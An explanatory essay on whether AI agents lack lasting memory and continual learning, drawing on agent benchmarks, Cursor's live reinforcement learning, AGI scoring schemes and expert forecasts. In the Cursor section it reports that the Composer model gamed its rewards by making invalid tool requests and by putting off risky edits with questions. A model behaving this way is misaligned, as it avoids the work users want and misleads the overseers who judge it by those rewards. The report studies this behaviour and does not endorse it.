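AI companies use their own agents for research, which is much less structured than a game. In a follow-up published in November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that take four to eight hours. In September, Help Net Security reported that more than half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents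 completed successfully still needed human intervention.

These figures imply a 50 percent horizon of no more than a few hours, far below METR's 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do because real work is messier, and that the gap is growing. METR accepts part of this. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

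Memory could explain another part of the gap. OpenAI presumably estimates how long tasks take researchers who know its systems, whereas METR times newcomers. Suppose a task takes a newcomer 12 hours but an insider only 3, because of what the insider has learned on the job. An agent that succeeds at it half the time has a horizon of 3 hours if measured against insiders and 12 if measured against newcomers, although its ability is the same.

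But a lack of lasting memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks for monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those for launching them, and 25 percent of those for writing code to run finished models, though all the agents presumably had the same kind of memory. Some of this work may depend more on knowing the company's own code, or it may be harder.

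OpenAI's success rates don't show whether agents need help because of poor memory or poor judgment. What people say when they intervene would be better evidence. If they mostly repeat things they have already told the agents, memory is the problem. If they mostly point out that an experiment doesn't answer the question, the agents lack judgment, which better memory might not give them.

Judgment seems to have been the agents' weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The authors had spent much longer on their questions than the agents had, so experience may have mattered, though two cases can't show how much.

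METR's November update found a similar weakness. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Missing memory is a plausible cause of the poor test designs, because METR's staff know which earlier tests disappointed them and why. It is a less plausible cause of the poor scoring, since most of what one needs to judge an argument is on the page. MIT Technology Review suggests a different reason, which is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and no program can check whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

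Agents can still be very useful without these abilities. According to the same report, a METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

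### What products call memory

Several features that companies call "memory" do not change the model's weights. ChatGPT can save short notes about a user, such as a preference for brief answers, and draw on earlier conversations. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also already use retained reasoning and compaction, the features that raised the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

Compaction helps an agent finish a long job, and saved notes help it recognise a returning customer. Neither gives the agent practice at a skill such as spotting a troublesome letter.

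### A model that learns from its users

At least one company does change a model's weights in response to live use. Cursor makes a program for writing software, and its model Composer suggests and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains it:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
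2. It turns users' responses into rewards, for example by checking whether they keep the model's edits.
3. It uses reinforcement learning to adjust all the model's weights.
4. It runs a set of tests to catch any abilities that have got worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

One round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In a comparison with live users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, reduced dissatisfied replies from users by 3.13 percent, and cut waiting time by 10.3 percent.

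This shows that a company can keep updating a product's weights from live use, at least for a while, without obviously ruining it. This may be partly because the model trains almost entirely on its own recent output, which *RL's Razor* found tends to cause less forgetting. The tests in step 4 also offer some protection, but only for the abilities they cover. Jackson and colleagues don't give figures for retention over months.

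However, all users share the same weights, so the model learns what helps programmers in general, not what one office knows. The rewards are also so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. Even 1 billion tokens is about 45 years of the insurance employee's reading, conversation and writing, whereas she learned about the garage from a handful of bills. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, but a small office would produce far too little material for this method.

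A model that learns from users can also learn the wrong lesson, a problem that fixed weights avoid. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail at a task, because doing so avoided the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both habits and changed the rewards. An insurance assistant that learned from complaints might likewise learn to postpone bad news if that reduced complaints, and a small office might take much longer to notice.

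### One ability out of ten

The most explicit claim that memory is the main gap comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. That is narrower than doing the full range of people's work, because it leaves out specialised job skills. They divide general intelligence into ten abilities, worth 10 points each:

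| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storing memories is the only ability on which both models scored zero. Sample tasks include recalling yesterday's grocery list and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed on earlier in the week. The paper describes long context windows and document search as "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness. It suggests a real solution might be a LoRA correction that keeps adjusting as the model gains experience.

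In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the earlier paper, and Laura Hiscott sort the remaining gaps by the size of the advance each would need. They think ordinary engineering can probably close all of them except memory storage, which needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models but probably not as large as the transformer.

That count depends on the list of abilities used by Hendrycks and colleagues, who assume that human cognition consists of many distinct abilities. They take these abilities from a theory that psychologists built with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. Factor analysis describes how people differ, so a mechanism that every healthy person had to the same degree would not appear as a factor, however essential it was. One mechanism could also produce several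 factors.

The scores suggest that many of the ten abilities don't need separate inventions. Seven of them rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although developers had to add image and audio input. The paper also cites research in which the abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computation used to train them. Storing memories is an exception, since its score did not improve.

But that zero depends on a decision about what counts as memory as well as on a measurement. A model with no record of yesterday can't recall yesterday's grocery list, however intelligent it is, but a product with saved notes often can. Someone who counts notes as memory would give such a product some of the 10 points. The balance sheet is a harder case because the system has to apply the new standard without a reminder.

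Adding up the points can also hide a severe weakness. H.M. would have lost little more than the 10 points for storing memories, yet he needed care for the rest of his life. The paper warns that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore combines the scores in a way that keeps strengths from making up for weaknesses. For retrieving memories, GPT-5 gets 67 percent for fluency and 0 for avoiding invented answers. The ordinary average of these two scores is 33.5, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, is 0.1.

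In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its scores predate Astra's success at learning unfamiliar games. A new assessment would probably raise several of those scores. The score for storing memories would depend first on whether the assessors let the model keep its notes.

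## What researchers expect

Researchers know most of this evidence and still disagree about whether scaling will be enough. Surveys roughly show how common each view is, although their questions are usually about when human-level AI will arrive, not what today's AI still lacks.

### What surveys have asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, did ask about scaling when it surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

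Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as the view of 76 percent of the 475 respondents on large language models, but the question covered every current approach. The figure is also probably based on fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. For example, slightly over 55 percent answered the questions about reasoning, and 31 percent answered those about AI with a physical body.

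The wording doesn't separate people who think AI needs one modest addition from people who think deep learning is a mistake, since both could answer "very unlikely". It also doesn't define "current". Reasoning models were new at the time, so some respondents may have counted them as current and others may not have.

Other answers suggest that many respondents had something other than memory in mind. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84 percent thought neural networks alone would not be enough. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought human-level reasoning would require at least 50 percent symbolic AI (explicit rules and concepts). There is no standard way to measure what percentage of a system is symbolic, so it is hard to know what they meant. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language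 models achieving AGI*, the report, written by 24 researchers, does list continuous learning and memory for events among the gaps, along with long-term planning and causal reasoning.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is mainly about dates. According to AIMultiple, 205 experts and 52 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) answered its questions in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

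The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2039 and 50 percent by 2050. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives overall chances of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

We can't infer from these dates how many ideas the experts think are missing. Someone who expected scaling to be enough could still give a late date because of the cost limit, or because AI has to excel in every occupation. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is closer to the question here, but its post on the results doesn't include the answers.

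The experts also disagree a lot, which the median doesn't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed earlier forecasts from the same panel and found that about half of the variation came from experts disagreeing with one another and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Is memory the only thing missing?

Patel based his June 2025 argument on his own work. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, such as ones to tidy up transcripts and choose clips. He rated the results at about five out of ten, which would be acceptable for a new employee. But he complained that he couldn't teach the models to do better, as he could a human editor. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does.

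Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in November 2025 but put more emphasis on another problem, that models generalise much worse than people do. If he is right, a model that never forgot anything might still need far more examples than the insurance employee to recognise a troublesome letter.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, leans towards thinking that human-level AI needs new ideas. In an interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He named continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning as likely areas. He listed more areas than breakthroughs, so he presumably expects one breakthrough to address several of them, or scaling to address some.

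Hassabis wants a model that changes as it works, not one that only has a user's data in its context window, and he said that nobody had solved this yet. He thinks DeepMind's best earlier work on the problem was AlphaZero and related systems, which kept improving on what they had already learned about a game. He doesn't know whether those methods will work in the real world, which is much messier. He is sure that large models like today's will be a key component of AGI, but considers it an open question whether they will be the only one.

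His list has changed over time. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a January 2025 interview in which he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. A year later, "reasoning" had become "long-term reasoning", perhaps because reasoning models had improved so much, while memory and planning remained. In February 2026, according to Sharma in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis also stressed consistency, since models that win medals at mathematics olympiads still make elementary mistakes.

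Amodei is more optimistic about known methods. According to Transformer, he said in August 2025 that Anthropic had "some evidence" that continual learning was easier than it seems. On Patel's podcast in February 2026, he suggested that it might not be a barrier, because training and a long context window could take models most of the way. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026) also quotes him rejecting the idea that developers will at some point build "something completely different". He may have meant only that progress will be gradual, which wouldn't rule out new ideas.

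Lambert, replying to Patel, expects products to achieve this by giving reasoning models much more of the user's context. He thinks developers who keep scaling will get this "for free".

Sutton and Javed think the whole approach is wrong. In their October 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton estimated that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also objects to the term "continual learning", because in his view all learning is continual and only the AI field treats it as a special case. Their company aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, the power a brain uses.

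Sutton says the ideas behind continual backpropagation can cure catastrophic forgetting, but the experiments he published with Dohare tested the method against loss of plasticity, not forgetting.

LeCun, whose 2022 design had no module specifically for long-term memory, also rejects language models as the foundation. In September 2026 the French publication Alliancy quoted him as calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His main objection is that they lack a good model of the physical world, so a language model with perfect memory would presumably not change his mind.

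| | Does memory need a new idea? | Is something else missing too? |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Probably | Memory is the main gap |
| Sutskever | Probably | Yes, better generalisation |
| Hassabis | Leans towards yes | Yes, including planning and consistency |
| Amodei | Probably not | Nothing completely different |
| Lambert | No | Not addressed in his reply to Patel |
| Sutton and Javed | They think they have the main ideas | Yes, most of intelligence |
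| LeCun | Not his main concern | Yes, world models |

Patel, Sutskever and Hassabis give similar answers about memory but differ on what else is missing. If continual learning were solved, Patel would think the largest obstacle was gone, Sutskever would still worry about generalisation, and Hassabis would still want better planning. Neither Sutton nor Amodei is very worried about forgetting, though they disagree about almost everything else.

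### The prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted on the podcast No Priors that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Some people online wondered whether Anthropic had made a discovery that other researchers didn't know about.

Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as satisfying. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that better notes and better use of long context windows will make a "prosaic" form of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, without a theoretical breakthrough. Its author noticed that Claude ignored an irrelevant note that another model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up. If being quite useful is enough, which is a modest standard, Douglas was at least partly right, since coding agents can already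 answer most questions about unfamiliar websites by searching records of past jobs.

A stricter standard would require the model's weights to change, as those of Cursor's Composer do, though not separately for each customer.

The insurance office would need more than that. After six months, its assistant would have to handle claims better than on its first day, including claims letters that nobody had written notes about. It would have to learn from a handful of cases, keep its other skills, and cost no more than the office could afford. By early December 2026, no company or university had published evidence of a system that does all this. Even with the best combination of methods that Zhang and colleagues tried, the system forgot most of what it had learned.

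Preventing forgetting might not be enough either. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that researchers concentrated on the wrong problems. An assistant that remembered every letter perfectly would still have to work out which details matter for the next claim.

A small prediction market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, sets yet another standard. It requires a major conceptual advance that applies to general language models, and a promising paper is not enough. Traders gave this a 40 percent chance in September 2025. The rules exclude gains that come simply from more scaling, so if Lambert is right, Douglas's prediction could come true while the market still resolved to no. But a new idea that made models better at handling long texts could count even if their weights stayed fixed.

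A company might also have a working method that it hasn't released. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many techniques for testing AI and controlling its behavior assume a single model that doesn't change. If a model kept learning from customers after it was tested, its developer would not know how it would behave, which is a good reason to delay a release. The lack of a product is therefore only weak evidence that the research has failed, though outsiders can't count unpublished results as evidence of success either.

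### How far to trust these views

Experts have often underestimated AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its 2026 survey on April 20, the best agent could complete tasks that take people 1.5 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes similar underestimates on three earlier tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

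At least one group of forecasters avoided this mistake. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to its survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. Their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, so they already expected fast progress.

These records are a reason to expect higher test scores than the median expert predicts. They are much weaker evidence about whether human-level AI needs new ideas, because the benchmarks mostly measure abilities that developers already know how to improve. An expert could underestimate how quickly agents get better at programming and still be right that agents won't learn on the job without a new method.

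Most of the people in the table also have a stake in the answer. Amodei's company sells language models, Sutton and Javed need support for a company built around learning from experience, and LeCun has started a company to build world models. Sutskever's company depends on the idea that there is still important research to do. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google's large research staff lets it pursue both scaling and new ideas, which makes uncertainty about the two sound like an advantage for Google.

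We can't dismiss their views for that reason, since people also start companies because of what they already believe. A statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interests. Hassabis has commercial reasons to say that AGI is close, but in January 2026 he put it five to ten years away and said that continual learning remained unsolved. His definition of AGI was very demanding and included the creativity of Einstein and Mozart as well as physical skill, so his date isn't directly comparable with Patel's.

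Patel, Sutskever, Amodei, Lambert and Hassabis made the remarks above before GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. That result might reasonably change someone's view of how quickly models can learn new rules, but it has less bearing on lasting memory, which the games don't test.

The forum post about Hassabis suggests asking people to forecast continual learning, planning, world models and creativity separately. Its author guesses that this would make most people expect AGI later. Separate forecasts would at least show which of the four each forecaster considers hardest. But nobody could simply combine them into a date for AGI, because one idea might solve several of these problems.
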